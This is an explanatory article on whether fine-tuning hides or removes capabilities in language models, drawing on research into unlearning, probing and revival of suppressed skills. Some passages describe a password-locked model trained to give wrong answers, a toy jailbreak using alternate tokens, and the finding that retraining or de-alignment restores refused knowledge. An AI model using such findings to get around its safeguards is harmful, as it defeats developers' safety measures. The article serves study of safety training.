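# Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over pretrained capabilities

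## What it means to hide a capability rather than remove it

Developers train a large language model in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning, a much shorter run of training on a smaller dataset or a reward, then turns it into an assistant and teaches it to decline some requests. A fine-tuned model often stops doing things it did before. It may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer show it. Much of the research on this question supports the second explanation, in which fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper of new behavior over abilities learned in pretraining. The difference matters when judging a model's safety, because a hidden ability may be easy to restore.

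Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B comes in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) ask both versions questions such as what the average IQ is in a given country. The base model gives a number, while the tuned version typically refuses. The number need not be true, and Shrivastava and Holtzman endorse no correct value. The refusal alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed inside the model.

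### The training stages and the parts of the model

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective as pretraining but changes the data. The model now trains on example conversations that pair requests with the replies the developer wants, some of which are refusals.

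In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and the model is trained to make the reply they judged better more likely. This teaches distinctions that are hard to write out as examples, such as how cautious to be.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, so this stage can overlap with preference training. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

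Fine-tuning in the broad sense covers all three later stages, which developers also call post-training. The updates are usually small. In the protocols of interest here, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is often ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average.

The cause of a refusal can lie outside the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. When those safeguards stop Fable 5.1 from answering, the ability is hidden rather than removed, because the weights are the same. It is harder to tell whether an ability is hidden or removed when the weights themselves have changed, as they have in Gemma's case.

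Inside such a model, each token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Call it r. Layer l updates it in two steps:

r̂ = rˡ⁻¹ + Attention(rˡ⁻¹)

rˡ = r̂ + MLP(r̂)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. Both add to the hidden state rather than overwrite it, so a number computed halfway up the stack can still be there several layers later, whether or not it ever influences the reply. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary (the logits), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

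### Capability, relevance and wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, gave precise definitions for all this. They split an input x into a part that identifies what to do and a part x_d that holds the data to do it to. A capability C is a map f from the data to answers. A model M with L layers possesses C if, for every input x in a stated domain, there is a layer l ≤ L at which a linear readout of the model's activations gives the right answer:

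Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

The readout can be at any layer, so a model that computes an answer partway through and outputs something else still has the capability. A claim that a model has a capability holds only on the stated domain. An 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers, and a model may recognize the sentiment of a passage in English but not in another language. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealized and do not expect every ability of a large model to meet it perfectly. With real models, the readout is right some fraction of the time, so anyone applying the definition has to decide what fraction is enough.

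Suppose a pretrained model has a capability f, and fine-tuning on a small dataset turns f into g∘f (apply f, then g), which gets every fine-tuning example right. The capability is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g∘f is also right on the whole distribution the examples came from, and *weakly relevant* if it fails beyond the examples. Recognizing sentiment, for example, is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same spirit. Spotting negation words is only weakly relevant. Because "not" tends to appear in complaints, a model can rely on it for some reviews, but this fails when a reviewer calls a film "not bad" as praise.

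The function g is the wrapper, and it can be very small. For example, a model that can count the letter a might be fine-tuned to count b on strings that always contain exactly one more b than a. The model can get every example right by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues reserved the term "wrapper" for changes on top of weakly relevant capabilities, and they could often trace these changes to particular neurons or layers in the later half of the network. In wider use, a wrapper is any small, localized change that transforms or blocks a capability's output but leaves the capability in place. A refusal can be a wrapper in this sense if f still produces the number and g replaces it with an apology.

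But a wrapper is only one of three things that fine-tuning might have done. Jain and colleagues distinguish a minimal transformation of the old capability (the wrapper), its deletion, and greater use of some other capability. A user who asked the IQ question would see the same refusal in all three cases. With a minimal transformation, tuned Gemma would still work out the number and then replace it late in the network. With deletion, the link between country and number would no longer exist. In the third case, the model would rely on something else it picked up in pretraining, such as how a careful person deflects a loaded question, and leave the number-giving ability intact but unused.

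### Suppression, removal and revival

*Suppression* means the behavior disappears while the capability or knowledge remains in the model. *Removal* means the weights no longer encode the information or computation. Much of this vocabulary comes from work on unlearning, training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between targeted removal, which addresses the effect of training data on a model's parameters, and targeted suppression, which addresses the model's outputs.

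Removing data is different from removing a capability. The usual "gold standard" for removal is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data. This is often prohibitively expensive, and Bogen and colleagues point out that it still does not guarantee anything about the model's outputs. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set and still get a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalize from the remaining data.

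Suppressing a capability is easier to engineer than removing it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, notes that suppression can act on the input, hidden state or logits. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning by which attackers it withstands. Suppression withstands attackers who can only send ordinary prompts. True forgetting would withstand even those with full access to the weights, but the survey considers that level of robustness an open problem.

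*Revival* is the return of a suppressed capability. Jain and colleagues use the term when they remove the wrapper, or train the model to forget it, and the old skill works again. Because enough training can teach a model a skill it never had, revival is evidence of a hidden capability only if the skill returns with much less training than it takes to learn anew. The natural control is a similar model that never learned the skill. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain that behavior alone isn't enough to tell a latent capability from an absent one, because both can start from the same score and improve as training data grow. They propose measuring how many bits of predictive structure training writes into the weights.

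### Outputs, hidden states and weights

An ability can persist in a model's outputs, in the hidden states it computes on a given input, or in its weights. Evidence about one of these does not settle whether the ability persists in the others.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 2 7B unlearn a set of news articles and found a gap between its outputs and its hidden states. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, the model answered 2004 after one unlearning method, but a small decoder trained on its hidden states at layer 28, three short of the last, produced the correct year, 2005. The pattern recurred across three benchmarks and a range of unlearning methods, which is harder to attribute to luck than one correct year, since a decoder that has learned to produce plausible years will sometimes hit the right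 one.

They also proved that the gap can in principle be as wide as one likes. Let S be the sensitive fact, R the final hidden state and Z the printed token. Pick a direction v in the space of hidden states such that moving R along v adds the same amount to every token's score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the output does not change. A fact stored along v is then fully present in R and invisible in Z. When the cancellation is imperfect by an amount ε, the information about S that reaches the output in context C is bounded:

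I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and μ_S is the average position along v for each value of the fact. The matching lower bound on I(S; R) does not depend on ε. A developer can therefore reduce ε to zero, so that the output reveals nothing about the fact, and leave the hidden state as informative as before. The theorem shows that such concealment is possible under its assumptions, but not that any given unlearning method works this way.

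A model's outputs can also understate what it knows when nobody has tried to hide anything. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. It compared scores based on the model's token probabilities with scores from a classifier trained on its hidden states. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the classifier ranked answers better by 40% on average, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 samples, so repeated sampling is a weak test of whether a model lacks knowledge.

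It is just as unsafe to conclude that knowledge is gone from the weights because it can't be read from the hidden states. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, used hidden states to read which option in a multiple-choice question a model treats as correct. On a model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password, the readout found the concealed answer 93% of the time. After RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the hidden states for forbidden topics, the readout's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer (35%). But Dingeto accepts earlier findings that light fine-tuning restores some of the unlearned knowledge, so the weights must have kept part of what the readout could no longer detect. The readout also cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

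Even when a readout finds no trace of a capability, the hidden states may still contain it. RMU looks robust when researchers test it with simple linear classifiers, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal of information from RMU models with a decoder that generates free text.

A toy model makes these outcomes easier to tell apart. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the networks to stop outputting B. This lowered detection of B from 0.85 to 0.50, measured by AUROC, the chance that an input containing B ranks above one without it (0.5 is guessing). When training had left the hidden representation alone, restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised detection to 0.82. When training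 could also change the representation at full speed, the same repair left detection at 0.50, and a linear classifier's score on the hidden state fell from 0.87 to 0.51. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of B.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that made B's output larger but no more accurate. The output was stronger when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.16. A model that starts producing answers again has recovered a capability only if the answers are correct.

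### The linear probe

The standard instrument for reading hidden states is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict some quantity from them. Shrivastava and Holtzman feed the model a harmless sentence about each country and save the hidden state at one layer. Stacking these vectors gives a table A with one row per country. The list y holds the numbers to predict, such as the IQ figures that the model gives once a specially built prompt gets past its refusal. Ridge regression then finds the probe's weights:

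ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates and there are only about two hundred countries; without it, a probe could fit almost any list of numbers. With two countries and two coordinates the arithmetic fits on two lines:

A = [1 0; 0 1], y = (100, 80), λ = 0.25, so ŵ = (80, 64)

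new hidden state (0.5, 0.5): prediction = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 64 = 72

If predictions like that 72 track the true targets for countries left out of the probe's training data, the hidden states carry the information in a form that a very simple probe can use. Shrivastava and Holtzman prefer linear probes because a simple probe is less likely to learn the task by itself, though they grant that it still might.

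A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Dingeto built one for two-option questions that found the concealed answer 98.5% of the time. It detected the model's false answer and chose the other option, which is always correct when there are only two. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its accuracy fell to chance.

### The tests a judge can run

Six tests can help judge whether a capability is hidden or removed, but none covers outputs, hidden states and weights together. Below, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and a de-aligned model is one whose weights someone has changed to remove its refusals.

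| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small model with known contents | When researchers know exactly what a model can do, does fine-tuning delete it or cover it? |
| Compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning | Which weights and activations changed, and by how much? |
| Probe the hidden states | Does the model still represent the answer on this input? |
| Change the prompt | Can a different input bring the ability back with the weights untouched? |
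| Retrain briefly, alongside a never-trained control | Do the weights still hold enough for the ability to return faster than a new model could learn it? |
| Measure a jailbroken or de-aligned model | Once the refusals stop, how well does the model perform the task? |

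## Tests on small models whose abilities are known

Nobody can list everything a large pretrained model can do, so when one stops doing something after fine-tuning, an experimenter first has to show that it had the ability before. With a small model and an artificial task, the experimenter can train the ability in, check that it works, fine-tune the model and test what is left. These experiments are less realistic, since a network that counts letters has little in common with an assistant that declines a request. They can show what fine-tuning is able to do and under which conditions, but establishing whether it does the same in a large model requires separate evidence.

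Jain and colleagues, whose definitions of capability and wrapper appear above, ran their experiments on three kinds of small model.

### Three models with known contents

The first kind of model is compiled from a program instead of being pretrained. Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a software library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, to compile a program that counts the letter a in a string. The network has three blocks, each with one attention head and a two-layer MLP. Because they wrote the program, they knew what the network computed and where. They also compiled a program that sorts the letters of a string and returns the fifth largest.

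No learning process produced the compiled networks, so for the second kind of model Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters from scratch. The training data were strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, with a fixed probability for each choice, until only letters are left. Special tokens before each 250-letter string specified a task and a letter, for example to count every a in the last 40 positions. The model learned five families of task, which were counting a letter, counting a pair of letters, locating the sixth occurrence of a letter, locating the sixth occurrence of a pair, and naming the letter at a given position. They also controlled how often each letter was the one to be counted. In the most lopsided version, 999 of every 1,000 counting exercises were about a and one was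 about b.

The third kind of model writes English. TinyStories is a collection of children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter models to write stories with the features given in the labels, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Experimenters know less about these models than about the other kinds, because nobody can identify the exact computation that produces a twist. But they do know whether the training data contained twists, and they can train a control model on stories without them.

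### A shortcut that passes for counting

When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to count b, some runs used strings with the fixed gap from the earlier example, always one more b than a. Here is a short string of that type:

cabdbab: 2 a's and 3 b's; the count of a plus one is 3, which is right

Jain and colleagues also print a sample string for the compiled model in which the gap is not one, and there the shortcut fails:

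cadabcbadfbgcebbahjibdefihfegabgfhjcbeddhjibab: 6 a's and 10 b's; the count of a plus one is 7, which is wrong

The fixed gap is a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that isn't part of the task. The experimenters could change how often this shortcut worked by varying the share of fine-tuning strings that had the gap. They could also vary how well the model counted b before fine-tuning. A grammar model that had seen b in 0.1% of its counting exercises counted it correctly 27% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 99.9% for models that had seen it in 10% or 30%. The pretrained skill is weakly relevant to the new task in the 0.1% model and strongly relevant in the other two. All three models counted a almost perfectly.

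The table shows accuracies after 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning. Each iteration was one weight update on a batch of 96 strings. The learning rate was a tenth of the average used in pretraining. "Ordinary" strings lack the fixed gap.

| Share of b in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings with the gap | Counts a, ordinary strings | Counts b, ordinary strings | Counts b, strings with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
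| 0.1% | none | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.1% | all | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | none | 85.3% | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| 10% | all | 13.5% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 30% | none | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | all | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

When every fine-tuning string had the gap, all three models were perfect on strings with the gap and poor on strings without it. This is unsurprising for the 0.1% model, which had little else to rely on. The 10% model's result is stranger because it could already count b properly. Fine-tuning it to count b cut its accuracy on ordinary strings from 99.9% to 3.6%, as a shortcut that worked on the training data displaced a correct method. Relatively few counterexamples can prevent this. When only 80% of the strings had the gap, even the 0.1% model reached 85.7% on ordinary ones.

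Models kept their ability to count a best when they had already learned to count b before fine-tuning. Longer pretraining helps for the same reason. After 50,000 iterations of pretraining, the 10% model counted b correctly only 15.8% of the time, and fine-tuning without the gap then cut its accuracy on a to 10.9%. With 200,000 iterations of pretraining, its accuracy on a after the same fine-tuning was 85.3%.

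Judged by their outputs alone, most of these models seemed to have forgotten how to count a's, so the other tests check whether they had lost the ability.

### Switching off a few neurons

If a wrapper sits on top of the old skill, deleting the wrapper should bring the skill back. To find candidates, Jain and colleagues measured the model's error L on the old task, counting a, and estimated how the error would change if a given weight w became zero:

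L(w = 0) ≈ L(w) − w · ∂L/∂w

Deleting the weights with the largest product w · ∂L/∂w should lower the error most. In the grammar models, the experimenters scored whole neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) this way and deleted the top few in a single step, with no further training.

When models had seen very little b in pretraining and were fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore their ability to count a. Accuracy on b fell at the same time, as expected if those neurons carried the "add one" step. The wrapper could be even smaller in the compiled model, where deleting a single weight after fine-tuning on strings with the gap raised accuracy on a by more than 60%.

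It is hard to see how deleting only 15 neurons could create a counting procedure that was no longer there, even if picking the neurons by their effect on the old task guarantees some improvement. Jain and colleagues also checked whether the pruned model could be scoring well by outputting one common number every time. After they deleted the single weight, the compiled model still gave a range of different counts.

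The pruning result depends on the fine-tuning rate and on how many of the strings had the gap. At the highest rate in the grammar experiments (ten times the one in the table), the experimenters found a wrapper of this kind only when every string had the gap. In models that could already count b, they also found a different mechanism at that rate, an "inhibitor" that blocked the old skill, and deleting neurons only partly undid the block. At the lowest rate, they found such a wrapper for every mix of strings. The figure of 5 to 15 neurons therefore applies to gentle fine-tuning on data that offers a shortcut.

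### Reading the old count

Jain and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the output of each block to predict the number of a's. In most conditions, the probe did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the pretrained one, and its accuracy rose through the blocks in a similar way. Accuracy dropped only when the skill was weakly relevant and the model was fine-tuned at the higher of the two main learning rates.

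We would expect a probe to find the count of a in models that use the shortcut, because a network that answers "count of a, plus one" has to compute that count. For a more telling test, Jain and colleagues made the old count useless by training models to answer wrongly, giving the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. This is closer to what a developer does when trying to remove an ability. Probes could still read the count of a in most conditions.

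They then built a toy version of a jailbreak. During pretraining, three tokens all meant "count". One appeared with a, b and c, and the other two appeared only with a. They fine-tuned the model to count b when given the first token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a when the request used that token, but counted perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. The fine-tuned behavior therefore depended on which token was used. Even on requests that failed, a probe could read the count of a around the middle layers, so in this setup the model still represented the answer internally but did not output it.

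### Training the old skill back

Jain and colleagues tested for revival with reverse fine-tuning, which trains a fine-tuned model again on the original task. They used a lower learning rate than in the first fine-tuning, which makes quick recovery harder to explain as ordinary learning.

The grammar models counted a again after 100 to 1,000 iterations of training on a when the skill was strongly relevant, even if they had stopped counting it altogether, and after about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A control model that had learned to count b but never a in pretraining needed 4,500 iterations of the same training to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. Models trained to give wrong answers recovered about as quickly as the other fine-tuned models, and faster than the control or a model trained from scratch.

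The first result is convincing, because a model that recovers a skill in 100 iterations, when a similar model needs 4,500 to learn it, almost certainly still had the skill.

The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 iterations is, on its own, weak evidence that retraining revived the weakly relevant skill rather than partly relearning it. The skill came back with a third less training than it took to learn afresh, but 3,000 iterations at 96 strings each is 288,000 examples, nearly a third of the length of the fine-tuning that hid the skill. A model that had lost part of its counting ability might produce the same number. Two things still favor revival. The control was demanding, since a model that can count b has already learned most of what it needs to count a. The fine-tuned models also began to do well at the lower learning rate, where the control did not reach perfect accuracy. The pruning result,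 which comes from the same weakly relevant condition, supports revival without any retraining.

### Plot twists after 30 iterations

Jain and colleagues tried three ways of training the story models to stop writing twists. In *filtering*, they fine-tuned on stories without twists. In *randomization*, they did the same but added the label "Twist" to some of those stories, so that the model would learn to ignore the label. In *mix and match*, they replaced the label "Foreshadowing" with "Twist". They then retrained each model only on stories with twists and had it write new stories at intervals during the retraining. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was 92% accurate on held-out stories, classified whether each new story contained a twist.

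| Model | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomization, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomization, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
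| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 iterations, the six fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. However, several of them already wrote twists more often than the control at the start. The model filtered at the lower rate still wrote them in 69% of its stories, so there was little suppression to reverse. Only the two randomization models started at the same rate as the control, 12%, and they reached 56% and 44%.

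These rates are also noisy, as the jump from 88% to 50% and back up to 75% shows. All but one are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, 44% is seven stories and 31% is five. The starting rate of 12% would be two stories, and a classifier that is wrong 8% of the time could account for much of that. The comparison is clearer at 300 iterations, where the randomization models are at 69% and 81% and the control is at 44%, but the control has caught up by 3,000 iterations.

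The models' loss on stories with twists, which measures how badly they predict the text, is steadier evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it took only 30 to 300 iterations to fall to a level that the control never reached. The fine-tuned models must have kept something they learned about twists in pretraining.

Probes on the story models gave a similar result, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Jain and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the last ten tokens of a story and trained a probe to tell whether the story had a twist. Fine-tuning at the lower rate removed almost none of this information, and fine-tuning at the higher rate removed somewhat more. However, the probe tests whether a model can recognize a twist in a story it is given. Writing a twist presumably also requires other abilities, which the probe doesn't test.

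### Where fine-tuning did change the computation

The strongest evidence against a general "thin wrapper" rule comes from the same experiments. Attention in a compiled model can be inspected directly, and before fine-tuning, every position attends to the a's in the string. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this model to count b's at a small learning rate (10⁻³), it kept attending to the a's, never learned to count b's, and reached only 27% accuracy on ordinary strings. At 10⁻², with no gap in the data, the model learned a new computation, attending to b's as well as a's and counting the b's with 98.8% accuracy. Retraining at the very low rate of 10⁻⁴ then restored its ability to count a's.

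At a learning rate of 10⁻¹, the old skill did not come back, even after retraining at 10⁻³. One failed attempt at retraining doesn't prove the skill was deleted, but the attention maps also supported that conclusion. The original pattern was distorted, and the model had learned to count b by other means. When every string had the gap, however, the model kept attending to a even at this rate. The old mechanism stayed intact because the model still used it for the shortcut.

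In the program for finding the fifth largest letter, fine-tuning caused a different kind of damage. The new task was to find a letter at another rank, which still required the original sorting step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning left the sorting alone and changed only which position the model read, and accuracy reached 91%. At 10⁻³, it distorted the sorting that the new task needed, and accuracy was 28.5%.

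How far the weights move is therefore part of the explanation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, in a 30-million-parameter language model, the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, regardless of how long pretraining lasted. Jain and colleagues reasonably chose small learning rates because developers commonly use them, so their main result comes from models whose weights could not move far. A judge who knows that a developer fine-tuned at an unusually high rate should rely less on that result.

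### Facts about invented people

Retraining a model on a skill such as counting might itself teach the skill, whatever the learning rate. Facts about invented people avoid this problem, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements giving the birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city of 100,000 fictitious people. They taught it to answer questions about these people and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. At each stage they trained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% throughout the first 150 updates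 and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. Since the questions used for retraining did not contain the held-out answers, the model must have had those answers all along. If anything, the comparison understates the recovery, because the test after retraining required the exact full answer, while the test that measured the collapse required only its first token.

This is a cleaner demonstration than anything in the counting experiments. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the later half of the network, but Zheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), so an investigator who looks only near the output could miss a wrapper. During the first 150 updates, the weights moved in nearly the same space as when the model had first learned to answer questions, which Zheng and colleagues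 interpret as undoing that earlier learning. Later updates to the bottom layers moved in a nearly perpendicular direction. When they froze the bottom layers, accuracy on the old task after training on the new one rose from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached 22% at most. Even with the bottom layers frozen, the model still got more than half of the answers wrong.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly eroded. The fine-tuning data could not have retaught A, so the recovered facts had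 been in the weights during the collapse. When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, recall of both sets declined slowly and steadily, with no recovery.

They explain the pattern with a very small network that maps a person to an answer. Each person i has an input vector with a part common to everyone and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

hᵢ = W₁kᵢ, pᵢ = softmax(W₂ RMS(hᵢ))

Here μ is the common direction, eᵢ is random and specific to the person, and α sets how much they share. W₁ and W₂ are the trained weights, and RMS rescales the hidden state hᵢ to a fixed length. The answers to A lie in one half of the vocabulary. The answers to B and to the new facts lie in the other. Because all the inputs share μ, an update for one person moves everybody's hidden state. To a first approximation, the hidden state of an old fact a changes at the rate

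dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on a, so every old fact gets the same push, toward the half of the vocabulary that contains the new answers.

A made-up example shows why this hides a fact without erasing it. Suppose the correct answer to an old question in A scores 6, its closest rival in the same half scores 3, and the best answer in the other half scores 2. If the push adds 5 to every answer in the other half, that best answer rises to 7 and beats the correct one. The correct answer still leads its old rival by 3, and removing the push puts it back in first place. Palit and colleagues observed much the same in their small network, where most facts in A still ranked first within their own half at the lowest point of the collapse.

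The recovery comes from the rescaling. Let s be the size of the common push and σ the size of the part of the hidden state that is specific to each new fact. Then, up to a positive factor,

ds/dt ∝ σ γ_sh − s γ_ind

with γ_sh standing for how much the common direction favors the correct new answers, and γ_ind for how much the specific parts do. Early in training the specific parts point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the push grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_ind turns positive. Because the hidden state has a fixed length, a large common part now crowds out useful information, and training shrinks it again. When Palit and colleagues took the rescaling out, the old facts never recovered.

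Palit and colleagues then eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on the invented biographies by subtracting the common shift. In a pretrained language model, they restored the old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. The slow erosion instead comes from small changes specific to each fact, and as these accumulate, undoing the common shift helps less and less. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of fast suppression and slow drift in transformers trained on an artificial grammar.

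Palit and colleagues explain why hiding and loss can happen in the same run, which the counting experiments did not. Whether a fact is hidden or removed may depend on the fact and on whether the model has had 150 updates or 50,000. Their account also shows how a capability can disappear from the outputs and return without anyone trying to revive it, which should worry anyone who tests a model only once, partway through fine-tuning.

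In these studies a single shared change hid many facts at once, so retraining on half of them could restore the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by dividing the material to be forgotten into parts and training in stages. Each stage suppressed one more part while preserving those still to come, so that different inhibitors would suppress different parts. In experiments on synthetic tasks and large language models, retraining on some of the material then recovered less of the rest. The method adds inhibitors and is not claimed to erase the capabilities they suppress, so a capability that returns slowly under retraining may be well suppressed rather than erased.

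## Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning

Many developers of large language models publish both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so investigators can run both on the same text and compare their internals. The usual methods are to subtract one set of weights from the other, to copy activations from one model into the other, and to train a shared dictionary of features that describes both. Any of these methods can make a capability look more or less altered than it is.

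### Subtracting the weights

The simplest comparison takes a weight matrix before and after training and computes the difference:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

The size of ΔW shows how far training moved the weights. Its structure shows which inputs it responds to and in which direction it pushes them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used that structure to study how models learn to refuse. (Jain and Lubana had also worked on the counting experiments.)

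They again trained small models on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some material, because neither alone makes a request unsafe. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. After teaching the models to follow instructions, they trained them to answer unsafe combinations with a "null" token. They compared supervised fine-tuning, unlearning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that penalizes drift from the original model.

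Safety training sorted the models' activations into two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. For an input x with activation a(x), the measure was

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

where μ_U and μ_S are the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive τ means that x lies closer to the safe average. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers and moved further apart under the more effective training methods. In the unsafe cluster, 62% of the variation lay along one direction, compared with 12% in the safe cluster, which is in line with parallel work that traced refusal to a single direction.

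The weight differences explain where the clusters come from. ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and barely to safe ones, and most of what it added lay in directions that the original matrix could hardly produce. A made-up example with two coordinates shows the idea:

W_before = [1 0; 0 0], ΔW = [0 0; 0 1]

safe input (1, 0): output (1, 0) before training, (1, 0) after

unsafe input (1, 1): output (1, 0) before training, (1, 1) after

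The safe input gives the same output as before. The unsafe input still gives 1 in the first coordinate and now has a marker in the second that later layers can use to trigger a refusal.

Jain and colleagues also scaled the weight difference ΔW, using W_before + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 and beyond moved the clusters further apart and left behavior on safe inputs essentially unchanged. This is better evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows that ΔW causes the separation.

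They found similar clusters in Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, but they compared the pretrained models with the released chat models. The differences therefore include everything Meta did to make an assistant, not only safety training. ΔW also doesn't show whether the model still computes the answer to a request it refuses. The capability could remain intact after a marker is added, but later layers could also respond to the marker by dropping the computation.

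### Which layers change the most

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to doubt that fine-tuning has its effect wherever the weights or activations change most. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because the fine-tuned versions had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training and reinforcement learning could not complicate the comparison.

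Centered kernel alignment measures how closely two models match in the inputs they represent as similar, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Between the original and fine-tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it stayed above 0.98 for about the first 56 of 64 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end. This movement is harder to interpret because hidden states become much larger in the final layers of both models, so the same proportional change produces a bigger number.

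To measure weight changes, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models themselves. The attention weights of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed by about 0.05 per layer early in the network and by more than 0.10 in the final layer. (They did not measure the MLP weights.)

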